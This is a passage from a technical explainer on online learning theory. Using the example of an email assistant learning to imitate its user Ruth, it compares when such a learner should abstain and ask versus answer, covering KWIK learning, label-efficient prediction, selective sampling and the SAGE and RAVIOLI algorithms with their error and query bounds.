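With a million rules and one error allowed, the learner at first answers only if fewer than 1,000 rules (0.1 per cent) disagree with the majority. If it makes an error at that stage, more than 99.9 per cent of the rules agreed on the wrong answer, so the vote would not warn Ruth that this reply, out of thousands, was the doubtful one. Allowing more errors lets the learner answer despite more disagreement. With five allowed, it starts by answering even when up to 10 per cent of the rules disagree.

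Ruth could keep the permitted errors away from contracts by giving her assistant two learners. One would handle messages that might commit her to something and would be allowed no errors. The other would handle the rest and would be allowed five. This works only if the assistant can sort the messages without error, and sorting them also requires predictions about Ruth.

#### Infinite classes

When the class is infinite, a learner can't count votes, but it can measure volume instead. Sayedi and colleagues do this for rules that give each of *d* features a weight and accept when the weighted sum is positive. The surviving weights form a region in *d*-dimensional space. Each new example splits the region in two, and its label rules out one of the pieces. The learner answers if one piece is a small enough share of the whole, and abstains otherwise. Exact volumes are hard to compute, so the learner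 estimates them by drawing random points from the region and counting how many fall on each side.

They also scale every input to length one and assume that none comes closer than some distance γ to the true boundary. The adversary that defeated the real-valued cut-offs can then no longer place its inputs in an ever narrower gap. The learner makes at most *k* errors with high probability, and its abstentions grow in proportion to *R*^(1/*k*) log *R*, where *R* = (1 + √*d*/γ)^*d*. For ten features and γ = 0.1, *R* is around 10¹⁵. Allowing five errors reduces the factor *R*^(1/*k*) to about 1,060.

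### When the learner cannot consult every rule

Like the halving algorithm, the minority-vote rule is impractical for classes of realistic size, because it needs a vote from every surviving rule and there are too many. Suppose Ruth accepts an invitation if it has at least one feature from her own list, such as coming from an existing client or offering a fee. This kind of rule is a *monotone disjunction*. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so a hundred features give about 10³⁰.

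Sayedi and colleagues have a fast algorithm for this class. It sorts the features into those on Ruth's list, those off it and those it has not settled, and at the start none are settled. Then it treats each invitation as follows:

- If a feature on the list is present, it accepts, and this is certainly right.
- If every feature present is off the list, it declines, and this is certainly right too.
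- Otherwise, if two or more unsettled features are present, it accepts. If Ruth would have declined, all of them must be off the list.
- If exactly one unsettled feature is present, it abstains, and the label settles that feature.

Each error settles at least two features and each abstention settles one. There are *n* features in all, so an algorithm that makes *M* errors abstains at most *n* − 2*M* times, and *M* is at most *n*/2. With 20 features, the adversary may force ten errors and no abstentions, four errors and twelve abstentions, or no errors and twenty abstentions, and the learner can't choose which.

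Errors and abstentions together never exceed *n*. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller total, because an adversary can send invitations with one feature each and make the learner either guess or ask every time. The adversary can therefore force *n* errors on a learner that never abstains. Whenever a question is less bad for Ruth than an error, the algorithm with abstentions does better in the worst case.

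A more cautious version of the learner lowers the limit on errors to *n*/3. It abstains when exactly two unsettled features are present, and if Ruth says "yes", it records the two as a pair of which at least one is on her list. Each later error then settles at least three features, partly because ruling out one member of a pair puts the other on the list. If the learner makes *M* errors, it abstains at most 3*n*/2 − 3*M* times. With 20 features, the assistant makes at most six errors and asks at most 30 questions.

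With unlimited computing time, the minority-vote rule reduces the errors to about *n*/log *n* with about *n*² abstentions. For a thousand features, the bound is roughly 100 errors and 97,000 abstentions, while the fast algorithm could make 500 errors but would abstain at most 1,000 times. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) shows that *n*/log *n* is essentially the limit, because the abstentions of any learner whose errors grow more slowly must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes close to the limit, with errors on the order of *n* log log *n*/log *n* and abstentions on the order of *n*² log log *n*.

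They also show that, for any fixed fraction ε, a learner can hold its errors to ε*n* with a number of abstentions that is linear in *n*. But the constant in front of *n* is 1/ε raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/ε. If we ignore the unspecified constant in that power, holding errors to a tenth of the features gives a factor of 10¹⁰²⁴. A thousand yes-or-no features allow only about 10³⁰¹ invitations, so a learner that memorized Ruth's answer to each one would have a better bound. The result shows how the trade-off behaves as *n* grows without limit, but it is of little use to an assistant with a few hundred features.

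### The learner has to find out that it was wrong

All these savings depend on an assumption in the model of Sayedi and colleagues that the learner sees the correct label after every round, including the rounds in which it answered. This matters a great deal once the learner may err, but it would change nothing in KWIK learning with exact labels, where every answer is correct and the label would only repeat it.

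The assistant that declines every reference code until it makes its one mistake will never find out about that mistake if Ruth sees only the invitations it passes to her. If the event she is waiting for sends a reminder each month under the same code, the assistant will decline every one, so the guarantee of one error fails and there is no limit on the number of errors.

No deterministic learner can keep any of the saving if labels arrive only when it abstains. Suppose it guarantees at most *k* errors. The adversary picks an input on which the surviving rules disagree and repeats it up to 2*k* + 1 times. If the learner answers every time, it must give the same answer at least *k* + 1 times, and that answer is wrong under one of the surviving rules. To keep its guarantee, the learner must therefore abstain at some point. The adversary then gives whichever label is less informative and moves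 on to another input. It can force as many abstentions this way as it could from a KWIK learner. For the reference codes that is again 2ⁿ − 1, however many errors Ruth is willing to forgive, so her tolerance can only delay the assistant's questions.

An imitator that acts alone is in this position by default. Ruth could supply the missing labels by reading all the assistant's replies each evening. The bounds would then hold, with some allowance for the delay. If the same invitation came thirty times in one day, the assistant could get all thirty wrong before she looked. Reading a reply is quicker than writing one, but she would have to read every reply for as long as she used the assistant, whereas the questions in the table eventually stop.

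Sometimes the learner gets labels without asking, but often only after one kind of answer. Li and colleagues mention a model of this, *apple tasting*, in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts one particular label. A person finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Ruth's mail is similar. If the assistant accepts a dull dinner, it appears in her calendar and she will complain. If the assistant declines an interesting one, she may never hear of it. With the reference codes, the strategy that needed only one error was to decline everything, but here declining brings no feedback. If the assistant accepts unfamiliar codes instead, it will hear about its errors, but it may have to accept 2ⁿ − 1 invitations that Ruth did not want before it finds the one she wanted.

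## Keep the average error low on a budget of labels

An assistant that hears from Ruth only when it asks can repeat an error forever, unless it sometimes asks about messages it already has an answer for. It has to pick those messages at random, because an adversary can predict any fixed pattern and send the damaging messages when the assistant won't ask.

In the example of the 20-digit reference codes, each time a code arrives that could still be the one for Ruth's event, the assistant declines, and then with probability 1/20 it asks her whether it should have accepted. If her event sends reminders under the same code, the assistant wrongly declines at most 20 of them on average before it asks, and then it accepts the rest. If each of the other codes arrives once, it asks about roughly 52,000 of them, while a KWIK assistant would ask about roughly a million. The rate of 1/20 comes from *Adaptive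 Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023), and is the lowest at which the paper's proof preserves the halving algorithm's bound of log₂ *N* errors, which is 20 here.

### A budget of questions

Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced the learner that answers every input and then decides whether to request the label. They assume that one of *N* candidate rules is perfect. Papers in this area call these rules "experts", a word that imitation papers often use for the demonstrator. Helmbold and Panizza count an error only if the learner did not ask for the label, since a learner that asks could wait for the label before acting.

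They show that a learner must request nearly *N* − 1 labels if its expected number of errors is to stay bounded however long it runs. A useful trade-off therefore needs a fixed number of rounds, *T*. Suppose the learner follows the majority of the surviving rules and may request *L* labels on average, with *L* at most *N*/3. The adversary divides the rounds into 3*L* equal blocks. In each block one rule gives "yes" and all the others give "no", and the adversary secretly picks one of these 3*L* rules to be the perfect one. On average the learner can request labels in at most a third of the blocks, so with probability at least 2/3 it requests none in the block where the perfect rule gives "yes", and it errs in every round of that block. The expected number of errors is at least 2*T*/(9*L*).

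With 1,000 rules, a million rounds and 100 labels, that is about 2,200 errors. A learner that asks for a label with probability *L*/*T* whenever the surviving rules disagree makes at most (*T* − *L*) log₂ *N* / *L* errors on average, or about 100,000. With at least 999 labels, a learner can ask at every disagreement and make no errors that count, so a budget of 10,000 is more than enough if one rule is perfect.

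### Weights instead of eliminations

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues don't assume that one of the *N* rules is perfect. Ruth may contradict herself or change her habits, and the adversary may choose each message and label based on everything the assistant has done so far, including its past coin flips, but it cannot foresee the next flip. In return, the learner only has to do nearly as well as whichever rule turns out best.

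For *n* rounds and about *m* labels, the algorithm adds a coin to the weighting method from Blum's lecture:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1, and answer each input with a rule picked with probability proportional to its weight.
2. After answering, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability *p* = *m*/*n*. On tails, leave the weights alone and go on to the next input.
3. On heads, ask for the label. Charge each rule its loss on this input (1 if wrong, 0 if right) divided by *p*.
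4. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × charge), where η = √(2*m* ln *N*)/*n*.

Dividing by *p* makes up for the errors the learner doesn't see in rounds when it doesn't ask. If the learner asks one time in a hundred, each error a rule makes when the learner asks adds 100 to that rule's estimated loss. In any round, the expected estimate is *p* times the rule's loss divided by *p*, which equals the rule's loss. The adversary can't bias this estimate, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the input.

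Suppose Ruth's assistant has 1,000 rules, a million messages and 10,000 labels. At fifty messages a day, the messages cover about 55 years, and the assistant requests a label about once every two days. With these numbers, a rule loses about 3.6 per cent of its weight each time it is wrong about a message whose label the assistant requested. A rule with 100 more such errors than a rival has about one forty-first of the rival's weight.

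### Where the bound comes from

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) gives the proof with its constants. The proof tracks *W*, the total weight of all the rules, which starts at *N*.

*W* always includes the weight of the best rule. If that rule's charges add up to *C*, its final weight is e^(−η*C*), so ln *W* falls by at most ln *N* + η*C*.

But *W* must fall whenever the learner does badly. Let *c* be the weighted average of the rules' charges in one round, which is the learner's own expected charge. No charge exceeds 1/*p*, and e^(−*x*) is at most 1 − *x* + *x*²/2 for positive *x*. From these two facts, ln *W* falls by at least η*c* − (η²/2*p*)*c* in that round. Adding up the rounds and comparing the two limits gives

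(sum of *c*) − *C* ≤ (η/2*p*) · (sum of *c*) + (ln *N*)/η.

On average over the coin flips, the charges equal the true losses, and the learner's total loss is at most *n*. Its expected regret is therefore at most

*n*η/(2*p*) + (ln *N*)/η.

The first term grows with η, because a learner that reacts strongly to each label also reacts to chance. The second shrinks with η, because a learner that reacts weakly takes long to abandon bad rules. The value of η in step 4 makes the two terms equal, and their sum is

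*n* · √(2 ln *N* / *m*).

For Ruth's assistant, this bound is about 37,200 more errors than the best rule makes, or nearly two a day. If the assistant asked every time, the bound would be about 3,700, so a hundred times as many labels reduce it only tenfold. The number of rules matters much less. With a million rules instead of a thousand, the bound rises to about 52,600, whereas a KWIK learner's worst-case number of questions would rise a thousandfold.

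Dividing the bound by *n* gives √(2 ln *N* / *m*) per round, which does not depend on *n*. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. The average regret goes to zero as *n* grows if the number of labels grows slightly faster than log *n* · log log *n*. For a million rounds, that product is only 86 (with logarithms to base 2), but with 86 labels the bound is still about 400,000 extra errors, so the result doesn't help Ruth in practice.

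The 37,200 is an average over the coin flips, and the actual regret might fluctuate widely around it, according to the book. The book's bound that holds with 95 per cent probability is about 254,000, nearly seven times as high. That version also aims for about 9,700 labels so that it stays within the 10,000.

If the assistant picks a new rule for every message, it could reply inconsistently to similar invitations. A "lazy" variant in the book picks a new rule only after it receives a label. Its expected regret has the same bound, provided the adversary fixes all the messages in advance.

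### Why no learner can do much better

The matching lower bound needs only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". The adversary secretly flips a fair coin once to set the probability that each label is "yes" at either 50.25 or 49.75 per cent. Among 10,000 labels the learner can expect 5,025 or 4,975 yeses, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 50. In each round the learner therefore follows the wrong rule with probability at least 0.28, and when it does, it is half a percentage point more likely to err. Over a million rounds, this gives at least 1,400 extra errors on average.

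The general form is 0.14 · *n*/√*m*. Choosing more cleverly when to ask would not help, because every label gives the same weak evidence. For *N* rules, with *N* a power of two and *m* not too small, the book proves a lower bound of 0.0384 · *n* · √(log₂ *N* / *m*), so the upper bound has the right dependence on *n*, *m* and *N*. The constants are far apart, though, so the true worst case for Ruth's assistant could be anywhere between 1,400 and 37,200 extra errors.

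If one error is again as bad as 100 questions, the upper bound on the total is lowest with a budget of about 326,000 labels, or one message in three. The total is then equivalent to 977,000 questions, not counting the errors of the best rule. Ruth could answer all the messages herself for the equivalent of a million questions and make no errors at all, so the worst-case guarantee gives her no reason to use the assistant.

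Deferring can improve the bound. So far the label arrives after the assistant has replied. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner may find out the best action before acting on *k* of its rounds, much as if Ruth wrote those replies. For a learner that gets no other feedback, its regret over *T* rounds with *N* actions is at most

2 · min{ *T*√(2 ln *N* / *k*), *T*² ln *N* / *k*² }.

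With 10,000 such questions, this bound is no better than the earlier one. With 100,000, it falls to about 1,400, compared with 11,800 for a learner that sees the label too late. The assistant makes no error on a message it defers, but the best single rule sometimes would, and that offsets errors the assistant makes elsewhere.

### Asking more when the rules disagree

An even coin wastes questions on messages about which all the good rules agree. For the case without a perfect rule, Castro and colleagues let the probability of asking depend on *x*, the weighted share of the rules that give "yes". The learner asks with probability

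4*x*(1 − *x*) + η/3,

or 1 if that is larger. Their η is √(8 ln *N* / *n*), about 0.0074 for Ruth's assistant. The assistant always asks about an even split, asks 36 per cent of the time about a 90–10 split, and still asks about one unanimous case in 400. Its regret bound is the same as for a learner that sees every label, which a sharper analysis puts at about 1,900 extra errors.

This method has no fixed label budget, and an adversary can make the assistant ask about nearly every message by keeping the weights evenly split. Castro and colleagues analyze an easier case, where one rule's expected loss in every round is at least Δ lower than any other rule's. The expected number of labels then grows roughly like √*n*/Δ², but the constants are large. For a million messages and a Δ of 0.5, √*n*/Δ² is 4,000, while their explicit bound allows about 411,000 labels. Once Δ is below about 0.32, the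 bound exceeds a million, so it no longer guarantees that the assistant will request fewer labels than there are messages.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They ran 225 cut-off rules over 50,000 rounds, with labels that became noisier near the true cut-off, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The learner requested far fewer than 50,000 labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner with every label. Neighbouring cut-offs are almost equally good in this setting, so Δ is tiny and the theorem does not explain the success. Ruth's mail may be similarly easy, but that isn't guaranteed.

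### Putting a price on abstaining

Another approach is to penalize questions instead of limiting them. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and *c* to an abstention, with *c* between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a pair of rules, one for what to answer and another for when to abstain, and the learner's total loss is compared with that of the best pair. The learner sees the label only when it answers, the opposite of KWIK learning, as if Ruth corrected the replies the assistant sent but never said what she did with the messages it left to her.

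With *K* pairs and *T* rounds, the regret is at most √(2(*c*² + 1) *T* ln *K*). Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and a million messages, and each abstention adds a loss of *c* = 0.01. If one pair never errs and abstains on 5 per cent of the messages, its total loss is 500, and the learner's expected loss is at most about 4,200. Errors could account for nearly all of the learner's loss.

KWIK learning, which treats errors as infinitely bad, corresponds here to letting *c* shrink to zero. But the regret bound stays at about 3,700 as *c* shrinks, so the learner may still make thousands of errors even when abstaining carries no penalty.

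### Whether a low average is enough

Random asking does little to protect Ruth from a particular error. Her assistant is as likely to ask about a lunch as about a contract, and it never learns of 99 per cent of its errors. Suppose one client sends 50 unusual messages and the assistant misreads them all. The chance that it asks about none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Even if it asks about one, the label reduces the weight of each rule that was wrong by only 3.6 per cent, so the assistant will probably misread the next message too.

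The average error can also be low even if the assistant makes a disastrous mistake. The theorem covers any losses between 0 and 1, so Ruth could score a botched contract as 1 and a botched lunch reply as 0.001. The assistant would then learn more from contracts, but the bound would equal the loss from 37,200 botched contracts. If she receives fewer contracts than that in 55 years, the guarantee gives her no protection.

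*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) sets a stricter condition. For each arriving patient, a hospital either runs a test or predicts from symptoms whether the patient is ill. With high probability, its error rate so far must stay below a threshold α after every patient, not only at the end. An α of 1 per cent would still permit about 10,000 errors in a million patients. Over *T* patients, the method needs on the order of √*T* more tests than a hospital that knew the true model from the start, although even that hospital would keep testing a fixed fraction of patients. The guarantee assumes that patients come independently from one distribution and that the chance of illness follows a logistic model, a fixed formula that turns a weighted sum of the symptoms into a probability.

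Label-efficient prediction has an advantage for imitating someone as hard to model as a person, because its guarantee doesn't assume that the demonstrator's behaviour fits something in the hypothesis class. The other approaches, in their basic forms, all do. The KWIK assistant stopped asking because its class was wrong. An assistant that decides at random whether to ask would keep asking, see Ruth's refusals at five days' notice, and shift its weight to whichever rule fits her mail best, even if none fits exactly.

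Like any regret bound, however, this one guarantees little if even the best rule makes many errors. It also compares the assistant with other rules only on the messages the assistant actually received. If an early mistake offends a client, the other rules are judged on how they would answer the offended client, even though a better rule would never have caused the offence.

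## Ask only where the demonstrator's answer is in doubt: selective sampling

In selective sampling, the learner asks only about inputs it is unsure of, rather than choosing its questions at random. The earliest methods assumed that every label is correct, but later ones allow for a demonstrator who answers partly at random.

### Asking where the surviving rules disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the simplest version in the early 1990s. Their learner keeps a version space, the set of rules consistent with the labels so far, and asks for a label only when those rules disagree. KWIK enumeration uses the same test, but Cohn, Atlas and Ladner assumed that inputs come from one fixed distribution, which can greatly reduce the number of questions.

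Suppose again that Ruth's cut-off can be any length of time. An adversary who chooses the invitations can then make the assistant ask forever. If the invitations instead arrive in random order, the assistant is unsure about one only if its notice is closer to Ruth's cut-off than that of every earlier invitation on the same side. Among the first *t* invitations, at most two are the closest on their side, and each of the *t* is equally likely to have arrived last. The assistant therefore asks about the *t*-th invitation with probability at most 2/*t*. Over 10,000 invitations, it asks fewer than 19 questions on average and makes no errors.

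A learner that must never err can answer only when all the rules in its version space agree, and the best such learner answers whenever they do. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) attributes this result to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). If two surviving rules disagree about an invitation, either could be Ruth's, so either answer could be wrong.

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, is less cautious. The learner picks two surviving rules at random and asks for the demonstrator's answer only when they disagree. If a share *x* of the surviving rules give "yes", it asks with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). With Ruth's eight whole-day cut-offs, the assistant asks half the time about an invitation with four days' notice, but only 22 per cent of the time about one with a single day's notice.

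Both methods permanently discard a rule after a single contradiction. If Ruth absent-mindedly declines something she would normally accept, the assistant discards the true rule.

### A linear rule that asks when its score is small

Linear methods keep a weight for each feature of a message and correct the weights gradually, so one odd answer does limited damage. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear-Threshold Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2004) adds a coin flip to such methods to decide whether to ask for the answer. The version below uses the perceptron. Each message is a list of numbers *x*, scaled to length at most 1, and the learner starts with all its weights *w* at zero.

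1. Compute the score *p* = *w* · *x*, and answer "yes" if it is positive and "no" otherwise.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/(1 + 2|*p*|). On tails, go on to the next message.
3. On heads, ask. If the answer was wrong, add *x* to *w* when Ruth says "yes" and subtract it when she says "no".

The learner always asks when its score is zero, and asks one time in eleven when the score is 5 or −5.

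This rule limits even the errors that the learner never hears about. Suppose some list of weights *u*, of length 1, classifies every message correctly, and no message lies closer than γ to its boundary. The squared distance between *w* and *u*/γ starts at 1/γ², and algebra shows that each correction reduces it by at least 1 + 2|*p*|. When the learner answers wrongly, it makes that correction with probability 1/(1 + 2|*p*|), so every wrong answer, asked about or not, reduces the squared distance by at least 1 on average. The squared distance can't go below zero, so the learner makes at most 1/γ² errors on average. The ordinary perceptron has the same bound, but it needs a label in every round.

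With γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 errors, however many messages arrive, but the assistant keeps asking questions. Each correction adds at most 1 to the squared length of *w*, so after 100 corrections no score can exceed 10, and the assistant still asks about at least one message in 21. That is more than 47,000 questions over a million messages.

A small score can also mean either that Ruth is undecided about such messages or that the assistant has seen too few of them. Asking repeatedly helps only in the second case. *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) addresses this with a learner that estimates its weights by least squares and uses a bound on the estimate's error, both systematic and random, to decide whether to ask. The inputs can come in any order. With *d* features, the learner estimates the margin to within ε after about *d*/ε²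 questions, compared with *d*³/ε⁴ for the best earlier method. For 20 features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 2,000 questions instead of 80 million.

### SAGE: compare the estimated margin with its possible error

The SAGE algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues extends this comparison to any hypothesis class for which a good regression method exists. For yes-or-no answers, each hypothesis *f* gives a message *x* a score between −1 and 1, and the chance of "yes" is (1 + *f*(*x*))/2. Ruth's true scores come from a hypothesis *f*\* in the class. Her margin on a message is |*f*\*(*x*)|, so a margin of 0.2 means she gives her more likely answer 60 per cent of the time. An adversary may choose the messages, but Ruth's answers are random draws with these probabilities.

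SAGE relies on a *regression oracle*, a subroutine that predicts a score *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) for each message before receiving the label. The oracle's total squared error must be at most a known amount *R* more than that of the best single hypothesis. For a finite class, *R* grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The assistant replies "yes" if the predicted score is positive, and gives the oracle a label only when it has asked the demonstrator for one.

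To decide whether to ask, SAGE adds up, for each hypothesis, the squared gaps between its scores and the oracle's predictions on all the messages it has asked about. A hypothesis stays plausible while this total is at most a tolerance *B*. The width Δₜ is the largest gap between the oracle's score for the new message and the score that any plausible hypothesis gives it. SAGE asks if

|*f*ₜ(*x*ₜ)| ≤ Δₜ.

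If the oracle gives a lunch invitation a score of 0.3 and the width is 0.2, Ruth's true score lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the assistant accepts. With a width of 0.4, her true score could be negative, so the assistant asks. With more than two possible answers, SAGE queries the demonstrator when the estimated gap between the two most likely is at most a fixed multiple of Δₜ.

A single surprising answer no longer eliminates anything, because a hypothesis must differ from the oracle's predictions many times before it becomes implausible.

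### The proof for two answers

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *f*\* stays plausible throughout the run. If Ruth's answer is coded as 1 or −1, predicting a score *q* instead of her true score raises the expected squared error by exactly (*q* − *f*\*(*x*))². If the oracle were often far from *f*\*, its total squared error would exceed that of *f*\* by more than *R*, except by chance. The tolerance *B* = 2*R* + 8 ln(1/δ) allows for that chance.

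As long as *f*\* is plausible, the oracle's score is within Δₜ of Ruth's true score. If SAGE doesn't ask, the oracle's score is more than Δₜ from zero, so her true score has the same sign and the assistant's reply is her most likely one.

All the regret therefore comes from messages that SAGE asks about. Sending the less likely reply raises the chance of contradicting Ruth by exactly the margin |*f*\*(*x*)|. For any number ε, let *T*_ε be the number of messages with margin at most ε. Together these add at most ε*T*_ε to the regret. On any other message, a wrong sign means that the oracle's score is at least |*f*\*(*x*)| away from the truth, and this distance is more than ε. The added regret is then at most the squared distance divided by ε. The squared distances add up to at most *B*, so

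regret ≤ ε*T*_ε + *B*/ε.

The number of questions needs a separate argument. At most *T*_ε questions concern low-margin messages. If SAGE asks about a message with a larger margin, both the oracle's score and its error are at most Δₜ, so the margin is at most 2Δₜ and Δₜ must exceed ε/2. Some plausible hypothesis then differs from the oracle by more than ε/2, and this adds to its total. The *eluder dimension* of the class, a measure of how long inputs can keep surprising a learner that has fitted all earlier ones, limits how often this can happen. Up to constants and logarithms,

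questions ≤ *T*_ε + (*R*/ε²) × eluder dimension.

Both bounds hold for every ε at once, and SAGE never needs to know which ε is best.

### A thousand hypotheses and a margin of 0.2

Suppose the assistant has 1,000 hypotheses and Ruth's margin is at least 0.2 on every message. Then *T*_ε is zero for ε just below 0.2. A good regression method for this setting has *R* = 2 ln 1,000, or about 14. With δ = 0.05, the tolerance *B* is about 52, and the regret is at most 52/0.2, or about 260. The assistant therefore gives Ruth's less likely reply at most 1,300 times, whether it handles a million messages or a billion. With a million hypotheses, the regret bound would rise only to about 400.

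The limit on questions is much weaker. Each question requires a width of at least 0.1, so it adds at least 0.01 to the total of some plausible hypothesis. A hypothesis becomes implausible after about 5,200 such additions, so 1,000 hypotheses allow about 5.2 million questions. If each question counted against all the wrong hypotheses, about 10,000 questions would be enough. The eluder dimension measures where a class lies between these extremes. Sekhari and colleagues show that a learner with low regret cannot avoid some dependence of this kind.

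Their general proof, which covers any number of answers, has much larger constants. For a million messages, it gives a tolerance of about 1,100, a regret bound of about 44,000 and a limit on the number of questions of nearly 18 million times the eluder dimension. Ruth gets fewer than 18 million messages, so for her this version bounds only the regret.

If the messages come from one fixed distribution, a variant of SAGE can need fewer questions. It updates its test for when to ask once per period, at the start, and each period is twice as long as the last. Within a period, earlier messages then don't affect which later ones it asks about, so the usual statistics of independent samples apply.

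Ruth may also prefer to mark a reply right or wrong instead of writing the correct one. With two possible replies, this gives the assistant the same information, but with ten possible meeting times, "wrong" rules out only one. Under such feedback the regret bound also depends on the eluder dimension, because the assistant may have to send a doubtful reply to learn about it. This dependence disappears if Ruth marks two candidate replies, only one of which the assistant sends. The *B*/ε part of the regret bound then grows in proportion to the number of possible replies.

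### RAVIOLI: the same test in a sequence of actions

In a thread of messages, each reply affects what comes next. Sekhari and colleagues' imitation algorithm, RAVIOLI, runs one copy of SAGE for each of the *H* steps in an episode. The assistant acts first and then decides whether to ask what Ruth would have done. It tries to match a policy that always takes her most likely action.

Learning this policy from Ruth's old correspondence could take millions of threads. Suppose that every thread has 50 steps with two possible replies each, that only one sequence of 50 replies wins the client, and that Ruth picks the winning reply three times out of four at each step. Suppose also that the threads branch like a tree, and that what she does on one branch reveals nothing about the others. An assistant that always chose her more likely reply would win the client. But Ruth herself follows the whole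 winning sequence with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, so the assistant would need millions of old threads to see how she usually handles the last steps. With *H* steps, the number of threads needed grows roughly like (4/3)^*H*. Sekhari and colleagues state a larger lower bound of 2^*H*, but their construction supports only the smaller one.

An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on luck. It asks Ruth about the first step until it is confident which reply is better, gives that reply, and then asks about the second step. If it gets 56 answers at each of the 50 steps, or 2,800 in total, the majority answer is right at every step with probability at least 95 per cent.

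Another problem with applying SAGE directly to threads is that the bounds would count every low-margin message the assistant meets, including messages in strange threads that Ruth would never have been in. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver who is confident on ordinary roads but perhaps not in an emergency.

The proof solves this by comparing the assistant's thread with the one that Ruth's most likely replies would have produced. The two are identical up to the first message that the assistant answers differently, so those replies would also have led to that message. Any loss comes after this point and can't exceed a multiple of *H*, so the proof attributes all of it to that one message. If Ruth's margin there is small, the message counts toward *T*_ε. If it is large, the assistant was wrong about a clear case, and the regression bound limits how often that happens.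 The proof therefore doesn't depend on what Ruth would think of the strange messages that follow.

This argument makes the bounds larger, because one wrong reply can ruin an episode. Without low-margin messages, the regret is on the order of *H*²*R*/ε², compared with *R*/ε for SAGE. With 20 steps, a margin of 0.2, 1,000 hypotheses per step and *R* = ln 1,000, ignoring constants, the regret is about 69,000 steps' worth of reward, or 3,450 complete threads, compared with about 35 steps' worth for SAGE.

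### What the Cartpole experiments measured

Sekhari and colleagues tested a version of RAVIOLI on Cartpole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The learner could earn one point per step, up to 500, but never saw its score. The researchers first trained a policy that reached 500 and always kept the cart within two units of the centre. The demonstrator followed this policy within that range and acted at random outside it.

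DAgger, a standard imitation method that asks the demonstrator at every step, reached the top score in fewer rounds of training than RAVIOLI, but RAVIOLI asked far fewer questions. For the same number of questions, RAVIOLI also scored higher than a version of itself that asked at every step, even when that version got perfect answers everywhere. With several demonstrators, each reliable in only one part of the track, RAVIOLI again did better than the version that asked at every step and got noisy answers.

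The experiment is a good test of the theory about low-margin states, because the demonstrator was useless in exactly the states a good policy never visits. It is a weaker test of learning from noise, because the single demonstrator was never random inside the two units, whereas the theorem also covers a demonstrator who is right only 60 per cent of the time.

The implementation also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Finding the exact width means searching the whole hypothesis class, which Sekhari and colleagues can do efficiently only for simple classes such as linear functions. For their network with four hidden neurons, they replaced the strict tolerance with a penalty for deviating from past predictions, so the proof no longer applies. A user would also have to tune the size of the penalty, because small penalties mostly led to poor results.

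### Turning selective sampling into a KWIK learner

Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether a modified form of selective sampling could satisfy the KWIK conditions. The selective sampling methods of the time bounded only the expected number of errors.

SAGE's proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reply the assistant sends without asking is Ruth's most likely one, so all its errors fall on messages it asks about. If it lets Ruth reply to those messages herself, it makes no errors of this kind. Ruth may still send her less likely reply, but that is her own choice. On a message with a margin of 0.2, she would have sent the assistant's "correct" reply only 60 per cent of the time.

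SAGE fails KWIK's limit on questions. Suppose Ruth is exactly undecided about some kind of invitation, so her true score is zero. The oracle's score is within Δₜ of her true score, and therefore of zero, so SAGE asks every time. If one message in ten is like this, it asks about 100,000 of a million messages and learns nothing useful from nearly all the answers.

The assistant can fix this by asking only if |*f*ₜ(*x*ₜ)| ≤ Δₜ and Δₜ > 0.05. When it answers without asking, either its reply is Ruth's most likely one or her margin is at most 0.1, which means she is split 55–45 or closer. Each question adds at least 0.0025 to the total of some plausible hypothesis, so with 1,000 hypotheses and *B* = 52 the assistant asks at most about 21 million questions, however long it runs. The derivation of this limit doesn't depend on Ruth's true rule, so the limit holds even if her rule is outside the class,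 as the KWIK definition requires.

So the answer to Li and colleagues' question is yes for finite classes, if an "accurate" reply is one nearly as likely as Ruth's favourite. The limit of 21 million is impractical, but even for one kind of message, the assistant needs 738 of Ruth's answers to learn her chance of saying "yes" to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, by Li and colleagues' formula for estimating the bias of a coin. For linear classes, the least-squares learner from 2009 had already come close to a KWIK guarantee, because it estimates the margin to any chosen accuracy on any sequence of inputs. It improved on an earlier bound of *d*³/ε⁴, which is also Li and colleagues' bound for KWIK learning of noisy linear functions.

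Ruth may not want the assistant to settle her 55–45 cases, however. If she wants a low error rate overall, the assistant has to keep asking some questions even after it has learned everything about her. Baharav and colleagues prove this for their hospital, which must either test each patient or predict the result. Suppose it already knows every patient's chance of illness. Each test uses the same amount of the budget, and a test is most likely to prevent an error when the chance of illness is near one half. The hospital should therefore test the patients nearest to one half until its expected error rate is low enough. If a tenth of Ruth's messages are coin flips, the rest are certain and she accepts errors on 1 per cent of all messages, the assistant must always ask her about 8 per cent of her messages.

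### Abstaining where the demonstrator is undecided

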